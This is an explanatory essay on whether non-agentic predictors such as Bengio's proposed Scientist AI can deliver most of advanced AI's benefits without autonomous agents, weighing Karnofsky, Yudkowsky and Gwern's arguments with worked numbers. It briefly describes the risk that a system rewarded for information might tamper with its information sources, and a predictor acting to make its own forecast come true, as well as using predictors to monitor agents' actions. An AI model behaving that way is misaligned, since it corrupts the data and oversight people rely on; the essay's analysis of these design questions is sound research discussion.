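# Whether most benefits of advanced AI can be captured without autonomous agents

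## Agents, predictors and the meaning of "most of the benefits"

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions without a person approving each one. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that AI companies began to market agents in earnest at the end of 2024. Several researchers have since proposed restricting agents, mainly for safety reasons. How much people would lose under such restrictions depends on what they could still get from systems that only predict, explain and answer questions. Some researchers expect these systems to deliver most of what people want from advanced AI, including new science, better medicine and good forecasts. Others think much of the value comes from delegating long tasks, which a system that only answers questions cannot carry out.

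### One disease, three uses of a model

A predictor is a non-agentic system that returns probabilities, explanations or answers and takes no action itself. A language model serves as one when, for example, a research group asks it which proteins are likely to drive a rare muscle disease and it returns five candidates, each with a probability and a short explanation.

The group then asks the model for a research plan. The model's draft gives the order in which to test the candidates, the cells to use, and the results that would rule each one out. The plan may save weeks of thought, but it is still text, and people read it, change it and do the experiments.

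Finally, the group gives a system the whole project for a week. The system searches the literature, analyses patient data, orders reagents, books time on a laboratory robot, drops two candidates when the results come in and starts follow-up work on a third. Nobody approves the individual steps. This system is an agent, and giving it a whole task to carry out is delegation. In the earlier cases, the group asked for advice or for a single step.

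The same model could do all of this. The difference may lie entirely in the scaffold, the program code that calls a model repeatedly and connects its outputs to tools or actions. Mitchell and colleagues give examples in the form of one-line programs. The simplest prints the model's answer. In others, the answer determines which branch of the program runs next, or which function is called and with what inputs. Their "multi-step agent" is a loop in which the model's output determines both the next step and whether to continue. In their "fully autonomous agent", the model writes new code that the program then executes. A programmer can turn the printing program into the loop without changing the model.

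Autonomy is how much a system does between human decisions. If the disease group reviews the project every morning, the agent does a day's work between decisions; if someone must sign every order, it may do ten minutes' worth. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. They distinguish five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A very capable model can therefore run at low autonomy, and most proposals for doing without agents rely on this.

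Usage in the field is looser than these definitions suggest. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard meaning of "agent". They point out that even the leading companies differ, with OpenAI emphasizing accomplishing tasks independently and Anthropic emphasizing a model directing its own process and use of tools. These differences affect any estimate of what agents are worth, because two authors who agree on every fact about the project can still credit different parts of it to agents. Mitchell and colleagues define agents as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", and a model that only drafts the disease group's plan comes close to meeting that definition. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's definition, which *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts, requires goal-directed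 action across multiple domains with limited external control. A robot that runs one kind of test all night would fall outside it.

### The tool AI exchange

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known early case for doing without agents in 2012. He criticised the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of smarter-than-human AI, for neglecting what he called "tool" AI. His example, in the repost *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), was Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, change the settings and search again, or ignore it.

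Karnofsky distinguished agents from tools by what they do after calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a data set. An agent executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely consequences and other actions that scored well. Programmers can replace execution with a report wherever they can separate it from the calculation, which Karnofsky believed was possible in practically all modern software. He expected an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human breadth of ability) to be "extraordinarily useful" as a tool and far safer than as an agent. He did not estimate how much usefulness would be lost.

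His tool was not wholly passive either. He answered the objection that a system must act to gather data by saying that it could recommend what to collect, or use a small set of safe actions fixed in advance. He added that people could drop particular review steps once experience had shown that those steps worked. Later writers use "tool AI" more broadly, for AI that people direct and use for their own purposes. They disagree on whether a narrow system that runs unattended still counts.

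Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, responded with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Most of it concerns safety and the difficulty of building what he called a "planning Oracle", but parts of it bear on usefulness. He argued that reporting a plan is not a trivial step. If a system proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to verify that the protein folds as predicted. They must then either trust the advice or reject it. This is perhaps less damaging in medicine, because a trial can show that a drug works before anyone understands why. But trials are slow, and many decisions in business or policy cannot be tested in a trial.

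Yudkowsky also disputed that software naturally takes the form of advice. A computer reallocates its memory without asking the user. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, factory robots move themselves instead of directing a worker with blinking lights, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. In most such cases, he wrote, human advice costs too much or adds too little. The essayist Gwern Branwen later developed this line of argument. The examples show that autonomy is useful where decisions are fast, numerous and routine. They are weaker evidence about general agents, because each is a narrow system with a single job, and a society could forbid general agents while keeping all of these narrow systems.

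### What agents can do in late 2026

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were arguing about systems that nobody had built. Agents now complete long projects, though unevenly. The evaluation nonprofit METR tracks them by their 50% time horizon, which Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes as the human completion time of software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. METR's latest update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's press report *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, puts recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week. Some single runs have gone further. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues' *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions the translation of a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under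 two weeks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks of a few days' length, while people set the priorities and judge the results. Agents do less well on everyday company work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided and fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. The length of task that agents can handle also depends on how much failure a user can tolerate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons at 80% success and gets 26.7 hours by extrapolating from benchmarks, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its own internal work. Agents' judgement lags as well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows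 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although they placed the newest models' designs near the bar, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

### Three restrictions

"Without agents" can refer to quite different restrictions, and the forgone benefit depends on which one is meant. The forgone benefit is the benefit available with well-behaved agents minus the benefit available under the restriction.

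A training restriction forbids developers from training models by rewarding them for the outcomes of their actions. The disease group could still get its answers and its plan from a predictor such as Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose training to explain data rather than to achieve outcomes. This rule alone would also let the group put a scaffold around such a model and leave it running for a week, though its training would not have included practice at that kind of work.

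An execution restriction requires a person to approve or carry out each consequential action. Developers may train the model however they like, but a person must sign off before the reagents are ordered or the robot starts. How much this slows the project depends on which actions count as consequential. A rule that covered every database search would slow it far more than one that covered only purchases and experiments.

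A combination restriction forbids systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. It allows an unattended robot that runs one kind of test, or a highly intelligent general model that only answers questions. It probably forbids a general agent good enough to run the whole project alone for a week.

Depending on the rule, the same week of research might be done by a less practised agent, be done with interruptions, or have to be divided between narrow machines and a general adviser. Some proposals match none of these rules. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, oppose only fully autonomous agents, which can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. They look more favourably on semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. Many of the agents now on sale could be acceptable under their proposal.

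### The captured share

"Most of the benefits" is a claim about a fraction. The fraction in question is the captured share, the part of AI's total benefit that remains under a restriction:

captured share = (benefit under the restriction − benefit with no advanced AI) / (benefit with agents − benefit with no advanced AI)

Calculating the share of AI's benefits that a restriction captures requires subtracting the output that would exist without advanced AI. Suppose a country's yearly output would be 100 without advanced AI, 115 with it under some restriction, and 130 with agents. AI adds 15 under the restriction and 30 with agents, so the restriction captures 50% of the benefit and forgoes 15 units. Dividing 115 by 130 would instead give 88%, because both totals include the 100 units that don't depend on AI. The result also depends on the baseline. If "no advanced AI" includes the chatbots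 people already use, and output therefore starts at 110, the same restriction captures 5 out of 20, or 25%.

A different measure can give a different answer for the same country in the same year. The numbers here are invented:

| Measure | No advanced AI | Under the restriction | With agents | Captured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly output (index) | 100 | 115 | 130 | 50% |
| Healthy life expectancy (years) | 70.0 | 73.2 | 74.0 | 80% |
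| AI companies' yearly revenue ($ billion) | 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |

The share of the benefits kept without agents might be high for health, because good predictions pick better drug candidates and clinical trials take about as long whether people or agents organise them. It might be low for revenue, because customers pay little for an answer and much more for finished work. A doctor could therefore conclude that people in this country can have most of the benefits without agents, while an investor could conclude the opposite, and neither would have miscalculated. Revenue is a poor guide to welfare, since a cheap answer that saves a life adds little revenue. The loss can also be large even when the share kept is high. Here the restriction keeps 80% of the health gain, but the average person still loses 0.8 years of healthy life.

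The time horizon can raise or lower the captured share. When a restriction only delays a benefit, a longer horizon makes the loss look smaller. Suppose agents would find a cure in six years, and scientists with predictors would find the same cure in nine. Over ten years, patients have the cure for four years with agents and for one year under the restriction, so the captured share is 25%. Over fifty years, they have it for 44 years with agents and 41 under the restriction, so the share is 93%.

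If agents permanently raise the rate of growth, the share of the benefits that can be captured without them falls over time. If output grows by 2% a year with no advanced AI, 4% with advanced AI but no agents, and 6% with agents, then AI without agents captures half of the gain in output in the first year, 46% in the tenth and 28% in the fiftieth, because the gap compounds. Whether agents mainly bring discoveries forward or permanently raise the rate of growth is therefore one of the larger disagreements underlying the question, and people who differ on it can reach opposite answers from the same evidence about present-day systems.

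All of these figures are based on agents that behave well, which keeps the measure of benefits separate from the measure of harms. If accidents and misuse involving agents in the first example reduced output by 12 units a year, the net gain from agents would fall from 30 to 18, and a restriction that avoided those losses would capture 83% of it. With losses of 20, the share would reach 150%, and the country would be better off under the restriction. An author who counts such harms will therefore report a higher captured share than one who leaves them out, even if the two agree on how much useful work agents can do.

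## The case that prediction and explanation are enough

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and founder of the nonprofit LawZero, has developed the fullest version of the view that AI can be very useful without being agentic. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that understanding the world and acting in it are separable abilities. Humans have both, and developers who model AI on the human mind build both into their systems. Bengio thinks they could build only the understanding, and that this would lead to faster science and better healthcare.

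### Understanding without goals

Bengio and colleagues break agency into three components, drawing on frameworks by David Krueger and Max Tegmark. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it, affordances are the actions open to a system, and goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. A system can have a lot of one component and little of another, just as a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but unable to act. Scientist AI would have as much intelligence as possible, no goals, and only one kind of action, reporting probabilities. Bengio and colleagues think people might also be able to safely operate narrow tools that act by themselves, such as self-driving cars or drug-discovery robots, which have goals and affordances but little knowledge outside their task.

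Proponents describe scientific research as a cycle. Researchers form competing theories to explain their data, design experiments to distinguish between them, run the experiments, and add the results to the data. Forming theories and designing experiments are both matters of estimating what is probable, so a predictor can do them, while people run the experiments. This also applies to research on people, since a system doesn't need goals of its own to model someone else's. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, compares today's models to actors who have learned to imitate or please people, and Scientist AI to a psychologist who tries to explain why people say what they say.

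The 2025 paper also gives a reason to expect such a system to be capable. Describing how the world works usually takes much less information than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on one page, but playing Go well takes a large neural network. The equations of physics are short, but using them to predict a molecule's properties can take a great deal of computation. Developers could use scarce real data to identify the right theories, and use those theories to generate as many practice questions as their computers can handle. Bengio and colleagues point to AlphaGo, which surpassed human players by learning from games generated from the rules. However, AlphaGo's developers rewarded it for winning, so the example shows that generated data can produce superhuman skill, but not that developers can achieve this without rewarding outcomes.

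### "Many" benefits or most of them

Bengio and colleagues write that with Scientist AI, people could "reap many of the benefits of AI" without extreme risks, and elsewhere they hope for "many of the anticipated benefits". Their strongest statement is that Scientist AI might provide the benefits "in areas that matter most to society". This concerns which benefits people would keep. They do not estimate what fraction of the total these make up, or say that Scientist AI would deliver most of the benefits of AI.

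They also concede that agency "would be required to perform many of the tasks that humans execute". Bengio said in his 2025 talk that companies have a huge commercial incentive to build agents, because replacing some human jobs takes long-term planning and agency. To explain why companies are racing, the paper cites computer scientist Stuart Russell's estimate that human-level AI would have a net present value of about $10 quadrillion. A system that matched humans at everything would have the agency that Bengio wants to leave out, so this figure does not measure the value of predictors alone.

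Some of the benefits that Bengio expects also depend on agents. The 2025 paper lists three uses for Scientist AI: helping human scientists, checking the actions that agents propose, and helping researchers find out whether and how they could build a safe superintelligence. The second use requires that someone run agents. Monitoring agents is also the only example of a use that Bengio gives in the abstract of his 2026 conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*. The help to human scientists matters most for the question of what people could have without agents.

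The claim that prediction and explanation can capture most of the benefits, rather than just many of them, also assumes that health and knowledge are worth more than having routine work done cheaply, and that people can use a predictor's answers without losing much time. Many people would accept the assumption about value, but the one about time is empirical and depends on how good the predictor is and how much of the remaining work people must do themselves.

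### How Scientist AI would work

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current design. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. A language model also produces probabilities, but for the next word in a text. If most people who write about a drug say that it works, a model trained only to continue text will tend to write that it works too.

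To avoid this, developers would first convert all the training data into two kinds of record, a step Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven mathematical results go in as facts. Everything else goes in as a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. If the research group studying a rare muscle disease measures the level of protein A in a tissue sample, that reading goes in as a fact. A company's press release stating that protein A causes the disease becomes a record that the company said so on that date, and the Predictor still has to estimate whether the claim is true.

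Developers then train the Predictor to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that a perfect reasoner would hold after seeing the data. For theories, it follows this rule:

P(theory | data) is proportional to P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the theory before anyone looks at the data. In Scientist AI the prior favours short theories. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability, so a theory 10 bits longer starts out 1,024 times less probable. It can make up for this by explaining the data better.

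To answer a question, an ideal Predictor would average over the theories:

P(answer | data) = sum over all theories of P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose the data make it 80% probable that protein A drives the muscle disease and 20% probable that protein B does. A drug that blocks protein A has a 90% chance of helping patients if A is responsible, and a 10% chance if B is. The Predictor should estimate a 74% chance that the drug will help (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). A system that relied only on the more probable theory would estimate 90%, and the group might skip a cheap test that could have prevented a failed trial. Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum over all of them.

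The Predictor can answer immediately or use an Explainer, a trained model that proposes statements relevant to the question. If the group asks whether the drug will help, the Explainer might propose "Protein A damages muscle fibres" and "The drug reaches muscle tissue". The Predictor estimates how probable these statements are and what they imply for the answer. The system averages the results over several sets of statements, which it can show users as an explanation. Whenever a source has made a claim, the Explainer must include the claim's truth among the possible reasons the source made it. This lets the Predictor learn about unobserved facts. For example, if forty rival laboratories report the same effect, a real effect explains the reports more simply than forty separate mistakes would.

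Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. This is meant to prevent the problem in LawZero's example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then plays badly for Brazil so that the prediction comes true. Developers fix the dataset before training begins and judge the Predictor only by how well it accounts for that data. They can add later observations when they train a new version. Until then, users can include new results with a question, so the research group could ask what last week's experiment implies without waiting for retraining. But the Predictor cannot practise a task by trial and error in the world, as an agent can.

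Ordinary program code then releases the Predictor's answer unless the Predictor estimates that doing so would raise the risk of some specified harm by too much. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the system withholds the prediction. Research on toxins and pathogens also produces vaccines and treatments, so a cautious threshold would forgo some medical benefits even with no agent involved.

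### Requirements, not yet a system

Nobody has built this system. *AI Safety* (2026) calls Scientist AI a set of "design requirements", which accurately describes the 2026 paper. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but do not give a complete algorithm for it. Their accuracy results apply in the limit of enough data and computing power, and they do not work out how large the errors would be with realistic amounts of either. They also assume that the Predictor will learn to judge whether claims are true in fields where nearly all the data are records of what people have said. They give reasons for this assumption, such as that it is simpler to explain many reports by a single fact, but they say developers still have to test it.

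It is also unclear whether a Predictor could match current models. Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualized data contain all the information in ordinary text, plus labels for who said what, so a Predictor with the same data and computing power should learn everything a language model learns. They call this an engineering requirement and say they have not verified it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most attempts at safety by design either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from the standard way of training the best models. The long-term plan for Scientist AI departs in this way because it involves training the system from scratch. As of the 2025 paper, researchers had tried the proposed inference methods only on short theories in particular domains, using networks much smaller than those of leading models.

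There are no published performance results to settle the matter. None of the papers on LawZero's research page measures how accurately a Predictor answers questions. The page's one experimental paper tests whether existing language models can detect disturbances that researchers introduce into their internal activity. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves empirical validation to future work.

The evidence that people can get good science and forecasts without agents therefore has to come from other systems, and its relevance depends on the restriction. An execution restriction would let people keep using the best available models as advisers, however developers had trained them. A training restriction would rule out models that learned from rewards for the outcomes of their actions, so good results from those models would not show what a permitted predictor could do.

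### How a predictor can choose experiments

A system that only answers questions can still direct a research programme, by working out which experiment would teach researchers the most. The standard measure is expected information gain, the amount by which an experiment can be expected to reduce uncertainty. Uncertainty here means entropy, in bits:

H = −(sum over hypotheses of p × log₂ p)

where p is the probability of each hypothesis. If protein A and protein B are equally likely to drive the muscle disease, the entropy is 1 bit. If the group were certain, it would be 0. The expected information gain is the entropy before the experiment minus the average entropy after it, weighted by how probable each result is.

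Suppose one test identifies the right protein 90% of the time, whichever protein that is. After the result, the group will consider one protein 90% probable and the other 10% probable. The entropy is then 0.47 bits, so the group has gained 0.53 bits. A test that is right 60% of the time leaves the group at 60% and 40%, with an entropy of 0.97 bits and a gain of only 0.03. The group would have to run the weaker test at least 19 times, with independent errors, to expect as much information as one run of the better test provides. A researcher would prefer the better test without calculating anything, but might not guess how large the difference is.

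The value of a test also depends on what the group already knows. If earlier work had made protein A 90% probable, the more accurate test would gain only 0.21 bits, because it would usually confirm what the group already believed. A predictor that keeps track of these probabilities can recommend moving on to another question when further tests would add little information.

A real drug programme might choose among millions of molecules, doses and cell types, and nobody can calculate the gain from every combination. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network on imaginary experiments to estimate it. The system picks a candidate experiment, picks a theory according to its current probability, and generates a result that the theory would predict. It then compares the result's probability under that theory with its average probability across all theories. In the two-protein example,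 a correct result from the better test has a probability of 0.9 under the true theory and 0.5 on average, so it counts as log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits of evidence. A wrong result counts as −2.32 bits. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, is again 0.53 bits. After training on many such examples, the network can estimate the gain from an experiment without working through every theory and result. Another network then learns to propose experiments, favouring those with higher estimated gains, and a safety check removes dangerous or unethical ones.

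Developers reward the proposing network for a quantity calculated inside the model rather than for anything that happens in the world, so this reward should be compatible with a training restriction. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system rewarded for information might propose tampering with the sources of that information, and suggest excluding such options from the experiments it can choose from.

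Expected information gain measures how much information an experiment is likely to provide, not how useful that information is. An experiment could provide a full bit of information about a question that doesn't matter to any patient. People would still have to decide which hypotheses matter and whether the information is worth the materials and time.

### Learning about causes without acting

The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes two fundamental objections to this proposal. The practical one is that science is usually done best by actively seeking out information, so developers who prevent their AI from exploring will always be behind those who don't. The theoretical one is that a system can't work out what causes what without causal assumptions or actions of its own. The post argues that Bengio's conditional probabilities capture only associations, and that reinforcement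 learning, in which a system acts and receives rewards, is the kind of training that lets AI learn new causal models.

The point about causes is correct for passive observation. Suppose a study finds that people with more of protein A have weaker muscles. The protein might be weakening the muscles, damaged muscles might be releasing the protein, or a faulty gene might be doing both. The researchers might also have recruited mostly people with both high protein A and weak muscles and people with neither, which would create the pattern by itself. Each explanation can be made to fit the same data. If two explanations predict exactly the same observations, observing any number of additional patients has an expected information gain of zero bits. Lowering the level of protein A in some muscle cells could provide up to one bit, because the muscles should recover if the protein is the cause and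 stay weak if it is only a symptom.

A commenter on the post replied that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, because causes generally come before effects and people are usually right when they say one thing causes another. The post's author answered that a system using these assumptions would only be indexing human knowledge, and that timing reveals little about causes. This answer is convincing for new discoveries, where no reliable human account exists. In the muscle disease, timing would help only if someone had measured both the protein and the weakness before patients became ill.

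The better reply is that somebody must intervene, but it need not be the predictor. If a technician lowers the protein level and records the result, the record supports the same conclusion as if an AI agent had ordered the change. Scientific data already include many human interventions, such as drug trials and gene knockouts, and a predictor can learn from all of them. Bengio and colleagues also define the Predictor's theories as causal models, not just associations, and require it to answer questions about what would happen if someone intervened. Their accuracy argument assumes that as the dataset grows, it becomes informative enough about the causes at work. People have to make that assumption true by running the right experiments, which they can identify from the calculation of expected information gain.

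In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues also consider the practical objection that competitive AI must run experiments, ask questions and adapt as it goes. They reply that people or ordinary program code can do these things while the Predictor itself remains non-agentic. A program that acts on the Predictor's answers could make the whole system an agent, so proposals that use one fall between having agents and doing without them, while the pure version of the view relies on people to do this work.

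A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the forum post announcing the 2025 paper of the same name, argued that the line between agents and predictors is too sharp, because a system trained to classify chess moves by quality becomes an agent as soon as its outputs are treated as moves. The commenter meant this as a criticism of the safety claims, but it also supports the case for predictors, because it implies that a person who plays the highest-rated moves will play as well as the agent would. In chess, at least, evaluating the moves provides nearly all of the value, and having a person play them only adds a delay.

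### What it costs to have people run the experiments

The size of that delay decides how much the reply concedes. Bengio and colleagues give no figure for it. A rough model helps to show where it would matter. Suppose an agent can start the next experiment immediately, whereas a person takes a day to read the predictor's recommendation, approve it and set up the work. These numbers are invented:

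| Experiment | Time to run | Cycle with an agent | Cycle with a person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation | 1 hour | 1 hour | 25 hours | 25 |
| Test on cultured cells | 14 days | 14 days | 15 days | 1.07 |
| Clinical trial | 3 years | 1,095 days | 1,096 days | 1.001 |

Waiting for people would severely slow the simulations but hardly delay the trial. Predictors are therefore well suited to the later stages of medical research, where the pace depends on patients and biology. They are much less suited to software, chip design and AI research, where many experiments take minutes or hours.

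Approving experiments in batches reduces the delay. If a person approves 24 one-hour simulations at once, and they run one after another, the batch takes 48 hours instead of the 24 it would take without approval, and the ratio falls from 25 to 2. But the later simulations in a batch cannot use the earlier results, so batches work well for screening a list of candidate drugs and badly when each result determines what to try next. A predictor that picks more informative experiments also saves time, because the group needs fewer cycles and waits for people less often. But an agent using the same predictor would also need fewer cycles, so the ratio of the group's time to the agent's would stay the same.

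Laboratory robots could remove more of the delay. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), a post by a British research funding agency, describes AI systems coupled to autonomous laboratories, which generate hypotheses, design and run experiments, process the results and start again. ARIA sees "potential for massive acceleration in knowledge discovery", but adds that these are early days. This is an expectation rather than a measured result, and the acceleration would have several sources. A predictor could supply the hypotheses and designs, and a robot could carry out an approved protocol overnight. The clearest loss would be the speed gained by letting the system choose and start the next experiment by itself. Some of that speed might survive, because Bengio and colleagues are open to narrow autonomous machines, and a robot that can only run one type of test would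 probably qualify.

The model also leaves out any human work beyond approving and setting up each experiment. In practice, someone has to notice that a cell line is contaminated, work out why an instrument keeps failing, or find a supplier when a reagent runs out. A predictor can advise on each of these problems, but only after a person recognizes and describes it. If such work takes up most of a project, better predictions will speed it up much less than estimated in the table, and an agent that could do the work itself would have a larger advantage.

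Besides slowing work down, a training restriction could make the predictor itself worse. In his 2025 talk, Bengio said that the reasoning models of 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, had broken through barriers in reasoning and programming that he had expected to last for many years. OpenAI trained those models with reinforcement learning. Scientist AI would have to reach the same level by a different method, learning to produce explanations consistent with one another and with the data. This may be easiest in mathematics and programming, since a proof or a program's output counts as a fact in the Predictor's training data and developers can generate as many as they like. In biology, facts of that quality come mostly from slow and expensive experiments. If this method produced a weaker predictor, people would get worse hypotheses and less informative experiments, and even clinical research, where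 handovers add almost no delay, would lose some of its benefit.

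## The case that much of the value requires delegated action

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the best-known statement of the opposite view, also starts from handovers between people and machines. Gwern argues that systems that only compute answers, and leave people to review and act on them, will lose to agents because they will be slower, more expensive to use, and less intelligent. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett use economic statistics to reach a similar conclusion in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They argue that most of AI's economic value lies in ordinary work, which somebody has to carry out, and that research is a smaller part of the economy than AI companies suggest.

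### The person as the slowest step

Gwern's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a job takes, and the machine's part becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a human accounts for a fraction h of the time a task takes, even an infinitely fast machine cannot speed up the task by more than a factor of 1/h. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, so speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed. A competitor without an overseer would beat it to every trade.

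Human approval takes up a larger share of a job's time as the AI gets faster. Suppose an AI spends nine hours on a job and a person spends one hour checking it. Skipping the check would save 10% of the time. If the AI becomes 100 times as fast, its part takes 5.4 minutes, and skipping the check would make the whole job about 12 times as fast. Gwern concludes that firms will eventually replace the person with an AI, even one that is worse in many respects, if it is much faster or cheaper.

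Amdahl's law describes how long one job takes, which is not always what matters. A firm can run many jobs at once and hire more people to check them, so the main cost is their wages. But needing more people can also be a serious constraint. Gwern reports that the US Air Force relied so heavily on drones that it struggled to hire and keep enough people to oversee them.

Human involvement can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", humans and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, weaker players were doing well by choosing among moves the programs suggested. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings. Chess is an extreme case because the program has all the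 information relevant to the game. Someone approving an experiment may have information the model lacks, such as that a freezer failed last night.

Gwern claims more broadly that people want results and accept advice only as a substitute. A traveller would rather be driven to the destination than be given an excellent route. This is plausible for chores and most paid work, but less so for a patient choosing between treatments or a scientist trying to understand a disease, because they want the explanation itself.

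Companies have since behaved much as he predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says AI companies are building agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. It cites 2025 announcements from OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Google. This is good evidence of what sells, but not of how much agents benefit people.

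The same caution applies to one of Gwern's examples. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting which one a user would watch next. It replaced that system with one trained by reinforcement learning, which accounted for how each recommendation would affect later viewing. A researcher who led the work called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. YouTube judged that improvement by its own measures, and viewers may have gained less than the company did. The recommender is also a narrow system, which a combination restriction would allow.

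### Choices inside and outside the machine

The second half of Gwern's essay, on intelligence, includes a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent can match the best tool, and it can do better whenever actions help. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act and enough time to benefit from exploration. The proof is consistent with an advantage of any size, including zero.

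To show that the advantage is large, Gwern describes many kinds of choice that make AI systems learn or reason better. He counts all of them as forms of agency, but few of them require the system to act in the world:

| What the system chooses | Example | Where the choice takes effect | Available to a predictor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which parts of an input to focus on | Attention | Inside the computation | Yes |
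| How long to work on a problem | Adaptive computation | Inside the computation | Yes |
| Which existing data to learn from | Training more on rare or difficult images | During training | Yes |
| The design of the network | Automated architecture search | During development | Yes, if developers run the search |
| Which new data to collect | Active learning, adaptive trials | In the world | Yes, if people collect the data |
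| Which moves to try in a game | AlphaGo playing against itself | In a simulation | Not if it learns from rewards for winning |
| How to move a robot arm | Learning to grip objects | In the world | No, though it can advise |

Attention has been the most successful of these methods. It lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others, and today's language models are built around it. But a restriction on agents would not forbid a model from giving more weight to one word than to another. Much of Gwern's evidence is of this kind. It supports his claim that choice makes systems more intelligent, but predictors can use the same methods.

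Whether choosing new data requires an agent is a closer question. Suppose a drug becomes toxic to cells somewhere between 0 and 1,000 units, and each test shows whether one dose is toxic. Finding the threshold to within about one unit takes on the order of 1,000 tests at random doses, but only 10 if each test uses the middle of the remaining range. Gwern cites a review by Burr Settles for the general result that, on a simple problem, choosing examples this way reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to log(1/ε). A predictor can select each dose and a technician can test it, so a group without agents would also need only 10 tests. The handovers would slow the group much only if each test were quick.

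Being able to act matters most when a system has to learn to control something. A dataset of random robot arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, because a grip requires a long and precise sequence, so a predictor trained on it would have no successful examples to learn from. An agent could keep trying its best sequence and improving it. Data from experts can also omit situations that experts avoid. Programs trained only on human games of Go, for example, can respond badly to strategies so poor that no human would use them. Gwern calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. His case for agents is therefore stronger for running a factory than for explaining a disease.

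The evidence since Gwern wrote the essay is mixed. Language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting text, without choosing their data or acting on anything. Gwern himself remarks on how well GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could imitate agents after this kind of training. But as his argument would predict, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning models whose progress surprised Bengio. Much of that training can consist of rewarding models for correct answers to problems. Whether a training restriction would forbid this depends on whether an answer counts as an action, so how much benefit the restriction would sacrifice could depend heavily on how lawmakers define "action".

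Gwern quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who predicted in January 2019 that within a decade, automated search would replace the hand-made training and design methods of the previous few years. The prediction is coming true in a broader form, with AI systems that help with research in general. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that some version of a loop in which AI helps develop better AI already operates, and that companies report faster internal research as a result.

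The two halves of Gwern's argument apply to different rules. A rule requiring human approval before an AI acts would cause delays and mean paying people to review its actions, while a rule against training models as agents could make them less intelligent. A society would face both drawbacks in full only if it adopted both rules.

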